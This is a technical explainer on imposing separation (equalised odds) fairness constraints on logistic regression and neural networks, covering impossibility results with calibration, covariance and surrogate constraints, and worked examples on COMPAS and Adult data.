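# Fairness constraints from logistic regression to neural networks: separation, constrained optimisation and results in high-stakes prediction

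## What does separation require of a classifier?

A fairness constraint is a condition, imposed during training, on how a predictive model treats different groups of people, such as men and women. Separation, also known as equalised odds, is among the most studied and requires a classifier to have the same error rates in every group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests were already proposing rival definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, and showing that they could not all hold at once. The modern argument dates from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer,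 replied that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and both findings are correct.

Researchers mostly used logistic regression and other linear models to develop methods for training a classifier under a separation requirement. Neural networks are harder to train under constraints, and how much of the earlier work applies to them depends first on exactly what separation requires.

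### Error rates in two groups

Each person has features x, such as age, income or blood pressure; a true outcome Y, which is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative); and a protected attribute G, which defines the groups between which the model's behaviour is compared. The model gives each person a score R, usually between 0 and 1. The classifier predicts a positive outcome (Ŷ = 1) if R exceeds a threshold t, and a negative one (Ŷ = 0) otherwise. The positive outcome may be desirable, such as repaying a loan, or undesirable, such as committing another crime, and this determines which kind of error hurts the person.

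The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Suppose a classifier handles 1,500 people in two groups. In group A, it flags 150 of the 200 positives and 80 of the 800 negatives. In group B, it flags 50 of the 100 positives and 80 of the 400 negatives.

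| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 150/200 = 0.75 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 0.10 | 80/400 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate (share of the group flagged) | 230/1,000 = 0.23 | 130/500 = 0.26 |
| Precision (share of the flagged who are positive) | 150/230 = 0.65 | 50/130 = 0.38 |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, brought separation into machine learning under the name of equalised odds. Their definition is that the prediction and the protected attribute are independent given the true outcome. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction this comes to

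For a binary classifier and two groups, A and B, separation requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in both groups. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y) for y = 1 and for y = 0, where Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and G is the group.

Separation requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). The classifier in the table meets neither condition, because the groups' true positive rates differ by 0.25 and their false positive rates differ by 0.10.

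Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement, under which only one of these rates must be equal across groups. Hardt and his co-authors chose the true positive rate because they had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. Where being flagged harms a person, as in crime prediction, the false positive rate is the natural choice.

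Independence, or demographic parity, ignores the true outcome and requires equal selection rates. The classifier in the table almost satisfies it, with selection rates of 0.23 and 0.26. An auditor who looked only at those rates might well pass the classifier, even though it flags 75% of positives in group A and only 50% in group B. Hardt and colleagues make the objection more sharply, noting that a lender could satisfy independence by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Independence also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their share of positives, whereas separation always allows one.

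*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states sufficiency as independence of outcome and group given the score: among people with the same score, the share of positives is the same in every group. Calibration within groups also requires the score to equal that share, so that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 are positive. Calibration within groups therefore implies sufficiency, and a score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by relabelling its values. For a yes-or-no prediction, sufficiency implies equal precision across groups. In the table, about two-thirds of flags are correct in group A but fewer than half are correct in group B, so the predictions do not satisfy sufficiency.

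Separation requires error rates to be equal across groups but doesn't limit how high they can be. A classifier that flags nobody satisfies it. So does a deliberately worsened version of the classifier above that, for members of group A, keeps the original answer 46% of the time, flags another 15% at random and clears the rest. Group A's true and false positive rates then worsen to group B's 0.50 and 0.20. Fifty more of group A's positives go unflagged and 80 more of its negatives are flagged, while nobody in group B is better off. Hardt and colleagues defend the criterion because it makes the decision maker bear the consequences of poor prediction in group B, which is an incentive to gather better data. The criterion cannot guarantee that the decision maker will do so.

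Separation also treats the recorded outcome as accurate. If Y records arrests rather than crimes, equal error rates will reflect any selectivity in the policing. Partly for such reasons, some researchers would use error rates as a diagnostic rather than a target. Cruz and Hardt (2023) acknowledge this position in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* but set it aside for their own purposes.

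### Scores and ROC curves

The definition extends from predictions to scores. A score R satisfies separation if R is independent of G given Y, which means that positives have the same score distribution in both groups, and so do negatives. Applying the same threshold to both groups then gives a classifier that satisfies separation. A score's ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Since each threshold gives both groups the same pair of rates, their ROC curves are identical.

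Sharing an ROC curve does not guarantee separation, because two groups can reach the same point on it at different thresholds, say 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. A common threshold then violates separation, though group-specific thresholds would restore it. Separation of the whole score is much stronger than separation of one classifier. A model whose error rates match across groups at a threshold of 0.5 may show a wide gap at 0.3, which matters if a hospital later lowers the threshold to flag more patients.

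### The conflict with calibration

Both groups in the table have a base rate, or share of positives, of 0.20. Suppose instead that group B has 200 positives and 300 negatives, and that the classifier flags 150 of the positives and 30 of the negatives. Separation holds exactly, with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups. But precision is now 150/180 = 0.83 in group B against 0.65 in group A, so sufficiency fails, and the selection rate is 0.36 against 0.23, so independence fails too. Both figures are higher in group B because its base rate is now 0.40.

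Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the second failure into one equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, any difference in the base rate p forces a difference in the false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Equal precision and equal true positive rates would therefore make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, however the score was built.

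*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding theorem for scores. It combines calibration within groups with a weak form of separation, which requires only that the average score of positives, and the average score of negatives, match across groups. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. If the conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of those two cases.

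In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show geometrically that a calibrated score can satisfy separation between groups with different base rates only if it makes no errors. In a group with base rate μ, a calibrated score must average μ. If FP is the average score of the negatives and FN is the average amount by which the positives' scores fall short of 1, then μ = μ(1 − FN) + (1 − μ)FP, so FN = FP × (1 − μ)/μ. On a graph with FP and FN as its axes, every calibrated score for the group therefore lies on a line through the origin, with a slope determined by the base rate alone. Separation requires both groups to have the same FP and FN. If their base rates differ, their lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin, where both error rates are zero.

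Pleiss and colleagues found that a classifier can be calibrated and still have one error rate equal across groups. However, the best available method withholds information from the group with the better predictions, giving a random portion of its members the group's base rate instead of their own score. They expected most practitioners to object to such randomisation in medicine or criminal justice. Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Beyond Impossibility*. A classifier that is accurate in both groups has little error to distribute unequally, so its violations of separation and of sufficiency can both be small. The conflict is most severe where prediction is poor and base rates are far apart, as is generally the case in predicting crime.

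The theorems also apply only when both conditions are imposed on the same output. A lender can keep a calibrated score and apply group-specific thresholds to it so that the decisions satisfy separation. The decisions will then violate sufficiency, even though the score still satisfies it.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores. The probability that Y = 1 given the features has the lowest logistic loss of any possible score, and it is calibrated in every group that the features identify. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a model that approaches this ideal will violate separation unless the training procedure prevents it.

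### The training problem

Logistic regression computes its score as R(x) = σ(w·x + b), where w·x is a weighted sum of the features, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A neural network for the same task computes R(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), where h(x) is a list of new features that the network builds from x in layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the previous one by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function, such as max(0, z), to every entry. Training adjusts the weights inside h as well as w. Logistic regression is the special case h(x) = x, in which the features are fixed.

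Separation refers only to predictions, outcomes and groups, so its definition is the same for both models. The training problem also looks the same on paper. With θ for all the adjustable weights, it is to

minimise the average loss over θ, subject to |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ ε and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ ε.

The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true outcomes, and ε is the largest separation gap the user will tolerate. Setting ε = 0 requires exact separation.

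Researchers measure the gap in different ways, so a limit of 0.1 can be strict in one paper and lenient in another. Cruz and Hardt take the larger of the two differences between groups, as does *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026). For the classifier in the table, this is 0.25. *FNNC* (2018), an early formulation for neural networks, compares each group with the whole population, and the largest deviation is then 0.17. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, average the deviations over groups and outcomes, which gives 0.09. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, uses conditional mutual information, the amount that the prediction reveals about the group once the outcome is known. It is zero exactly when separation holds, and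 it gives a single figure for any number of groups and outcomes.

A simpler alternative to the constraint is to add a penalty to the loss, equal to the gap times a fixed weight. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer constraints because a limit has an absolute meaning. A regulator or a hospital can specify a gap of at most 0.05 and check whether a model meets it. With a penalty weight of 3, the resulting gap is unknown until someone has trained the model and measured it, and several penalties can interact in ways that are hard to predict.

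Convexity largely determines whether the problem can be solved reliably. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as in a bowl. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set. In such a problem, if no nearby permitted point gives a lower value, no other permitted point does either. An algorithm can therefore keep moving downhill and stop when it can go no lower.

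The separation constraint is not convex even for logistic regression, whose loss is convex in w and b. Error rates change in steps, because a small change in w doesn't affect them until some person's score crosses the threshold. The usual remedy for logistic regression is to constrain something smoother, such as the covariance between group membership and the weighted sum w·x. *FairML* (2024), a software package for fair classification, likewise adds constraints on the weighted sum to the logistic regression problem.

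In a neural network, the loss itself is no longer convex. For example, a network with a single hidden unit might have the weighted sum v × tanh(ux), where tanh is an S-shaped function through the origin. The weights u = 1, v = 1 and the weights u = −1, v = −1 produce the same predictions. The midpoint between them is u = 0, v = 0, which gives everyone the same score. If the two original pairs of weights fit the data well, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either pair, which is impossible for a convex function. For networks with inequality constraints that the algorithm must estimate from samples, Kliachkin and colleagues found no existing method that is guaranteed to converge in the general case.

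One can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, one can alter the data or the features so that they reveal less about the group. But Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features that satisfy both independence and separation carry no information about the outcome. During training, one can solve the constrained problem above. After training, one can keep the model unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group. The decision maker must then know and use each person's group when making a decision, whereas a training constraint can be applied with group membership known only for the training data.

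## How is separation imposed on logistic regression?

Work on fair logistic regression began with independence rather than separation. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) used Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether a person has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes. When earlier researchers trained a simple probabilistic classifier on these records, the difference between the men's and women's rates grew from 0.19 in the data to 0.34 in the predictions. Leaving sex out of the features reduced the difference only to 0.28, because other features carry information about sex.

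Kamishima and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss of logistic regression, equal to a fixed weight times the mutual information between the prediction and the group. The penalty is zero when the average predicted probability is the same for men and women. It is calculated without the true outcomes, so it pushes the model towards independence.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, call a difference in misclassification rates between groups "disparate mistreatment". A classifier that avoids it for both false positives and false negatives satisfies separation. Zafar and colleagues' method also works where the law bars the decision maker from using a person's group, unlike the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed at the same time.

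### The covariance constraint

Let f(x) = w·x + b be the raw score, the number that logistic regression passes through σ to get a probability. With a threshold of 0.5 on the probability, the classifier flags everyone whose raw score is above zero. Let z be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let p be the share of people in group A. Over N people, the covariance between group and raw score is

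Cov(z, f) = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − p) f(xᵢ).

Each member of group A adds (1 − p) f(x) to the sum, and each member of group B subtracts p f(x). There are pN people in group A and (1 − p)N in group B, so the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' mean raw scores. The mean raw score of group A is w·x̄(A) + b, where x̄(A) lists the group's average features, and likewise for group B. The constant b cancels, leaving

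Cov(z, f) = p(1 − p) w·[x̄(A) − x̄(B)].

The average features depend only on the data, so the covariance is linear in the weights. The weights that keep it between −c and c fill a slab between two parallel planes, which is a convex set. Since the logistic loss is also convex, a standard solver will find the best permitted weights.

This constraint still aims at independence, because it compares the average scores of whole groups. To aim at separation, we repeat the calculation for each true outcome. Let u₀ be the difference in average features between the negatives in group A and those in group B, and let u₁ be the same difference for the positives. The constraint |w·u₀| ≤ c then targets the false positive rate, and |w·u₁| ≤ c targets the true positive rate. If the whole score satisfies separation, w·u₀ and w·u₁ are both zero, since scores with the same distribution have the same mean, but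 both can also be zero when the score violates separation.

With c = 0, the constraint reduces to a change of features, as *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) sets out for equal false positive rates. Suppose two features average 3 and 1 among the negatives in group A, and 1 and 0 among those in group B. The difference between the groups is u₀ = (2, 1), so the constraint is 2w₁ + w₂ = 0. Substituting w₁ = −w₂/2 turns the raw score into w₂(x₂ − x₁/2) + b. One can therefore run ordinary logistic regression on the single feature x₂ − x₁/2, which averages −0.5 among the negatives of each group. In general, each exact constraint reduces the number of features by one, so aiming at separation, which takes two constraints, reduces it by two.

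*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) applied the constraint to positives, which corresponds to equal opportunity, and tested it with support vector machines, another family of classifiers with a convex loss. The method beat the best existing methods on four of five datasets and was competitive on the fifth.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, proposed a single linear condition, equalised correlations:

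Cov(f, G) × Var(Y) = Cov(f, Y) × Cov(Y, G).

If features, group and outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, a linear score meets this condition exactly when it satisfies separation. Woodworth and colleagues also show that, for the squared loss, correcting the ordinary least-squares score after training gives the best linear score under this condition. However, a yes-or-no outcome is not normally distributed, and for such an outcome the condition only requires the covariance between group and score to be zero on average over positives and negatives. Group A's negatives can therefore score too high if its positives score too low by a compensating amount.

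### Equal averages with unequal error rates

A small example shows how the linear constraint can fail. Take four negatives in each group, with these raw scores:

- Group A: −1, −1, −1, 1
- Group B: −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5

Both means are −0.5, so the constraint on negatives holds exactly. But the classifier flags one of the four people in group A and nobody in group B, which gives false positive rates of 0.25 and 0.

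Raising b by 0.75 adds 0.75 to every score. The means are still equal, but all four people in group B now score 0.25, so the classifier flags them all. The false positive rate is 1 in group B and 0.25 in the other group. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that the constant b never affects a linear constraint of this kind, although it can completely change who gets flagged.

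The constraint works better when the scores of negatives have a similar distribution in both groups. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, equalising their means also equalises the false positive rates at every threshold. If both means are −1 but the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the false positive rates at a threshold of zero are 0.16 and 0.31.

The limit c is also hard to interpret. Halving w and b halves the covariance without changing any decisions, so a model can move towards a positive limit just by becoming less confident. Zafar and colleagues set c as a fraction of the unconstrained model's covariance. That makes the limit relative to the data, but it still isn't a limit on error rates.

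Donini and colleagues show that the approximation is good when a quantity Δ is small. Let sign(f) be 1 for people the classifier flags and −1 for everyone else. For each group, take the absolute difference between the mean of sign(f) and the mean of f. Δ is half the sum of the two groups' differences. The gap in error rates is at most half the gap in mean raw scores, plus Δ. They state this bound for positives, but the same argument works for negatives. In the example before the shift, the mean raw score is −0.5 in both groups, while the mean of sign(f) is −0.5 in group A and −1 in group B. So Δ is 0.25, which equals the gap in false positive rates.

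Donini and colleagues found small values of Δ in their experiments. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this does not help during training, because a limit on Δ would itself be non-convex. One can check Δ only after training, when one can measure the error rates directly instead.

Lohaus and colleagues also found that the linear constraint has less effect on more flexible models. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, varying the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated models. Tightening the limit reduced the gap in selection rates when regularisation was strong, but made no difference when it was weak.

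A flexible model can equalise the groups' mean scores without equalising their error rates, because it can change a few people's scores a great deal and leave the rest alone. Suppose the negatives score 1, 1, −1 and −1 in group A, and all score −1 in group B. The means are 0 and −1, which violates the constraint. Lowering one person's score in group A from −1 to −5 makes the means equal, yet the classifier still flags two people in group A and nobody in group B. A linear model with few features can rarely do this, because changing a weight moves many people's scores at once, but deep networks have far more freedom to do so.

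### Constraining the misclassified

Zafar and colleagues approximated the error rates more closely by leaving correctly classified people out of the covariance. For false positives, each person whose true label is negative contributes max(0, f(x)), which is the raw score if the classifier flags them and zero if it doesn't. In the first example above, this quantity averages 0.25 in group A and 0 in group B, so a constraint requiring zero covariance would rule out the classifier.

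The constraint is no longer convex, even for logistic regression. Suppose each group has one negative, with features (1, 0) in group A and (0, 1) in group B, and b = 0. Their raw scores are w₁ and w₂, so the exact constraint is max(0, w₁) = max(0, w₂). The weights (1, 1) satisfy it because both people score 1, and (−2, 0) satisfy it because neither scores above zero. If the constraint were convex, the weights halfway between them, (−0.5, 0.5), would also satisfy it. They violate it because the classifier flags only the person in group B.

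More generally, the average of max(0, f) over a group is a convex function of the weights, and the constraint limits the difference between two such averages. Subtracting a convex function amounts to adding a concave one, whose graph curves downwards. Convex-concave programming deals with this in steps:

1. Start from some weights, and replace the concave part of the constraint with its tangent there. The constraint is now convex.
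2. Solve the convex problem with a standard solver.
3. Take a new tangent at the solution and repeat until the weights settle.

A concave function never rises above its tangent, so weights that satisfy the approximate constraint also satisfy the original one. But the final weights can depend on the starting point. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the best solution.

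They tested it on 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data, 3,175 of them Black and 2,103 white. The features were age category, gender, race, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. They trained on half the data, tested on the other half and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives each gap as the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
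|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Constraint on false positives | 0.660 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Constraint on false negatives | 0.662 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Both constraints | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Extra weight on one group's errors, both rates | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Group-specific thresholds, both rates | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Without a constraint, the false positive rate was 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants. The two constraints together removed most of that gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They left a gap of 0.11 in the false negative rate, so the model still missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones. A simple baseline, which retrains the model with increasing weight on one group's errors, left slightly smaller gaps in both rates at almost the same accuracy.

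Zafar and colleagues think the remaining gaps are probably due to the small training set of 2,639 people. The formula may also contribute, because their covariance averages over everyone in a group, not just the negatives. Negatives made up 48% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants, so the covariance can be zero while max(0, f) averages about 1.3 times as much among Black negatives as among white ones. For false negatives, the same arithmetic permits a larger average error among white positives. Both remaining gaps are in these directions.

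On COMPAS, constraining either the false positive rate or the false negative rate narrowed the gaps between groups in both, because the group with the higher false positive rate had the lower false negative rate. Zafar and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which one group had higher rates of both errors, by 0.25 for false positives and 0.14 for false negatives. Constraining only the false negative rate on this dataset widened the false positive gap to 0.55. Constraining both rates nearly closed both gaps but reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

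Even when max(0, f) has the same average among the negatives of both groups, their false positive rates can differ:

- Group A: 1, −1, −1, −1
- Group B: 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1

The average of max(0, f) is 0.25 in each group, but the false positive rate is 0.25 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The constraint adds up how far people are above the threshold, so one large error in group A counts as much as two small ones in group B.

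In 2019, Wu, Zhang and Wu tried to guarantee a limit on the gap while keeping the problem convex. They put one convex constraint on an upper bound for the gap and another on a lower bound. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on a small artificial dataset and found that no classifier satisfied both constraints when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in each direction. Because a difference between two rates can never exceed 1, the constraints could be satisfied on this dataset only with limits too loose to guarantee anything about the gap.

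### Why an exact method is out of reach

Woodworth and colleagues prove that some such compromise is unavoidable in the worst case. Their theorem uses the hinge loss, the convex loss of support vector machines. The benchmark is the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss among those that satisfy separation exactly. In the worst case, it takes exponential time to find any classifier, linear or not, whose loss is within a small margin of the benchmark's and whose separation gap is also small. This holds for margins and gaps below 1/8, assuming that a well-studied problem about random logical formulas is hard.

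The proof starts from a classification problem known to be hard under this assumption and uses its data as one group. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a classifier with low loss and nearly equal error rates must also be accurate in the first group. An efficient method for fair classification would therefore also solve the hard problem. Methods that keep the true error rates in the constraint, such as the reductions method, face the same limit. Real datasets may be much easier than those in the proof, but if the assumption is true, no algorithm can be both fast and reliable on every dataset.

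Requiring separation at every threshold does not help because, as Woodworth and colleagues point out, a linear score can meet that requirement only for rather special distributions, unless it gives everyone the same value.

### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues propose an algorithm, SearchFair, that uses a convex approximation during training but judges each model by its actual predictions. It minimises

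average loss + λ × (approximate gap) + β × (sum of squared weights).

Here λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm adjusts this weight on the constraint until the constraint is met. The gap is positive if the classifier favours group A and negative if it favours group B. For equal opportunity, the gap is the true positive rate in group A plus the share of positives in group B that the classifier misses, minus 1. Replacing each step-shaped rate in this sum with a convex function that lies above it gives a convex approximation of the gap.

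Suppose the actual gap is 0.20 at λ = 0 and −0.10 at λ = 1. SearchFair trains a model at λ = 0.5 and measures its gap. If the gap is positive, the algorithm tries λ = 0.75 next, and if it is negative, λ = 0.25. Ten such steps narrow the range for λ to about 0.001.

This search requires the gap to vary continuously with λ. Lohaus and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. The most important is strong convexity, which the squared weights provide. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimum, and here that minimum moves gradually as λ changes, so the scores change gradually too. The gap in the population also changes gradually, as long as a negligible share of people lie exactly on the threshold. If a continuous gap is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them.

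Without convexity, the loss might have two local minima, and which one is lower might change as λ increases. The best weights would then jump from one minimum to the other. The gap could go straight from 0.08 to −0.05, and the search would never find a model with zero gap.

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with other methods on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and repeated each experiment ten times. SearchFair's gaps were always close to zero, and only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues did as well. On Adult, however, every method that achieved independence gave nearly everyone the same prediction. SearchFair also closes only one gap at a time. Separation involves two gaps and two multipliers, and repeatedly halving a single interval cannot set both.

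Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, add that a suitable λ may not exist. They show that with some approximations the search never reaches a model with a gap of the opposite sign. A linear approximation, which penalises the signed difference in mean scores, can even leave logistic regression without a minimum if there is no penalty on the squared weights. On Adult, this happened once λ exceeded about 0.066. The cause was a feature marking people who work in protective services, about 4% of the data. Training could make its weight more and more negative, reducing the penalty faster than the prediction loss grew. Regularisation keeps the weight finite, but it can still grow large enough to harm the predictions. The two-sided constraint |w·u₀| ≤ c avoids this problem because it also limits how negative the difference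 can be.

### What convexity and few parameters guarantee

For logistic regression with the linear constraints |w·u₀| ≤ c and |w·u₁| ≤ c, convexity guarantees the following:

- Some weights always satisfy the constraints, since w = 0 does, although it gives everyone the same score.
- Any local minimum is a global one, so the starting point does not affect the loss that a solver reaches.
- The duality gap is zero: optimising over Lagrange multipliers gives the same loss as solving the constrained problem directly.
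- With a penalty on squared weights, there is exactly one solution.

Having few parameters also helps ensure that a result on the training data holds in the population. Donini and colleagues prove that the gap in mean scores on the training data differs from the population gap by an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of positives in each group. For the actual error rates, Woodworth and colleagues' bound grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. For a linear classifier, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one.

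Several things were never guaranteed, even for logistic regression:

- Meeting any of these relaxed constraints does not ensure equal error rates, and the limit c does not translate into a limit on the separation gap.
- No known algorithm efficiently finds the best linear classifier under exact separation for every dataset.
- Convex-concave programming may stop at a solution that is not the best one.
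- There may be no value of the multiplier at which the gap is zero, and a model with zero gap may be no more useful than a constant prediction.

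## Which approximations of the error rates work in a neural network?

Gradient descent trains a network by computing the derivative of the objective with respect to each weight, then moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. It can't use an error rate directly, because an error rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. The error rate's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the rate jumps.

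One can do without derivatives and search for the best classifier by mixed-integer programming, but this scales poorly to large datasets, as Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. A network therefore needs a surrogate, a smoother function g that replaces the step from 0 to 1. For false positive rates, the surrogate gap is

Δ = (mean of g(f) over group A's negatives) − (mean of g(f) over group B's negatives),

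where f is the raw score. Training then minimises the average loss plus λΔ. Here group A is the one with the higher false positive rate at the start, so lowering Δ should help. The same formula applied to positives targets the true positive rate, and separation requires both.

### Five surrogates

Bendekgey and Sudderth compare five choices of g. The table shows the value of each for a person far below the threshold (r = −5) and far above it (r = 5), the lowest value the surrogate gap can take, and the limit it places on the true gap. The true step function has values 0 and 1, and the true gap cannot go below −1.

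| Surrogate | g(r) | g(−5) | g(5) | Lowest Δ | True gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | −5 | 5 | −∞ | no limit |
| ReLU | max(0, r) | 0 | 5 | −∞ | no limit |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−r)) | 0.007 | 0.993 | −1 | 1 + 2Δ |
| Log-sigmoid difference | log(1 + e^r) | 0.007 | 5.007 | −∞ | no limit |
| Log-sigmoid sum, group A | log₂(1 + e^r) | 0.01 | 7.22 | −1 | Δ |
| Log-sigmoid sum, group B | log₂(1 + e^(−r)) | 7.22 | 0.01 | | |

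The linear and ReLU surrogates, which Zafar and colleagues use in their two constraints, can both be zero when error rates differ. So can the sigmoid surrogate, which compares mean predicted probabilities, as *FNNC* does. For example, if two negatives in group A have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and two in group B both have 0.4, the means are equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the false positive rates are 0.5 for group A and 0 for group B. The formula in *FNNC* also divides by the number of people in each group instead of the number of negatives. If negatives make up 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the measured violation is zero only when the mean probability for group B's negatives is a third higher than for group A's.

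The log-sigmoid sum adds the two groups' averages and subtracts 1. Like SearchFair's approximation, it replaces the step in each rate with a function that is never below it, so the result cannot understate the true gap. However, this bound is loose. When negatives have the same mean score in both groups, it is always at least 1, and no classifier can have a gap above 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require group B's negatives to score at least 1.6 higher than group A's on average, which would probably replace the original gap with one in the other direction. The sigmoid's limit has the same problem, since it guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 only once Δ has fallen to −0.475.

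Bendekgey and Sudderth train models with a range of multipliers, measure each model's true gap, and look for a multiplier that brings the gap within the tolerance. They set no limit on the surrogate, so it only has to guide training towards a smaller true gap.

How well a surrogate approximates the error rates depends largely on people with extreme scores, who dominate the linear and ReLU surrogates. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classed 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS as unusually far from a linear classifier's threshold, almost all of them on the positive side. The sigmoid avoids this problem by flattening out at extreme scores, but its gradient at a raw score of 10 is only 0.00005. If the model wrongly flags someone with that score, the penalty does almost nothing to correct the error.

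### Penalties with no minimum

An unbounded surrogate can also leave the objective without a minimum, as the linear one did on Adult. Bendekgey and Sudderth's theorem gives the multiplier above which this happens. The derivation is short for the linear surrogate and equal selection rates. In this case, Δ is the difference in mean raw score between all members of group A and all members of group B.

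Lowering a non-negative feature's weight by a large amount t reduces each person's raw score by t times their value of the feature.

- For positives, the logistic loss rises by about as much as the score falls. For negatives it falls, but never below zero. If p₁ is the share of positives and μ₁ the feature's mean among them, the average loss rises by roughly t p₁μ₁.
- The mean raw score falls by tμ(A) in group A and by tμ(B) in group B, where μ(A) and μ(B) are the feature's group means. The penalty therefore falls by λt[μ(A) − μ(B)].

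If the second amount is larger, a bigger t is always better. This happens when

λ > λ* = p₁μ₁ / [μ(A) − μ(B)].

Suppose the feature marks an occupation held by 8% of group A, 2% of group B and 2% of positives, and that a quarter of all people are positives. Then λ* = 0.25 × 0.02 / (0.08 − 0.02), or about 0.083. At λ = 0.1, lowering the weight by 1,000 adds about 5 to the average loss and takes 6 off the penalty, so the objective falls by about 1. Each further reduction of 1,000 has the same effect, so the weight falls without limit. At λ = 0.05, the same reduction takes only 3 off the penalty, so the objective rises and the weight stays finite.

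This failure can have little effect on accuracy. Only 0.5% of people in the example are positives with that occupation, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. But the model gives each of them a practically zero probability of being positive, which makes the average loss enormous. On Adult, too, the damage was obvious in the mean log-likelihood (the average logistic loss with its sign reversed) but hard to see in the accuracy.

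For other surrogates, what matters is the slope of g at extreme scores. Let δ₋ be the slope far below the threshold and δ₊ the slope far above it. There are two cases:

- If μ(A) > μ(B), the weight can run to −∞ once λ exceeds p₁μ₁ / (δ₋[μ(A) − μ(B)]).
- If μ(A) < μ(B), it can run to +∞ once λ exceeds p₀μ₀ / (δ₊[μ(B) − μ(A)]), where p₀ and μ₀ are the share of negatives and the feature's mean among them.

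A slope of zero rules out the corresponding case. The threshold for a model is the lowest one that any of its features produces.

The equal-opportunity version for false positive rates replaces μ(A) and μ(B) with the feature's mean among each group's negatives. If 10% of group A's negatives and 2% of group B's have the occupation, the linear surrogate's threshold is 0.005/0.08, or about 0.063.

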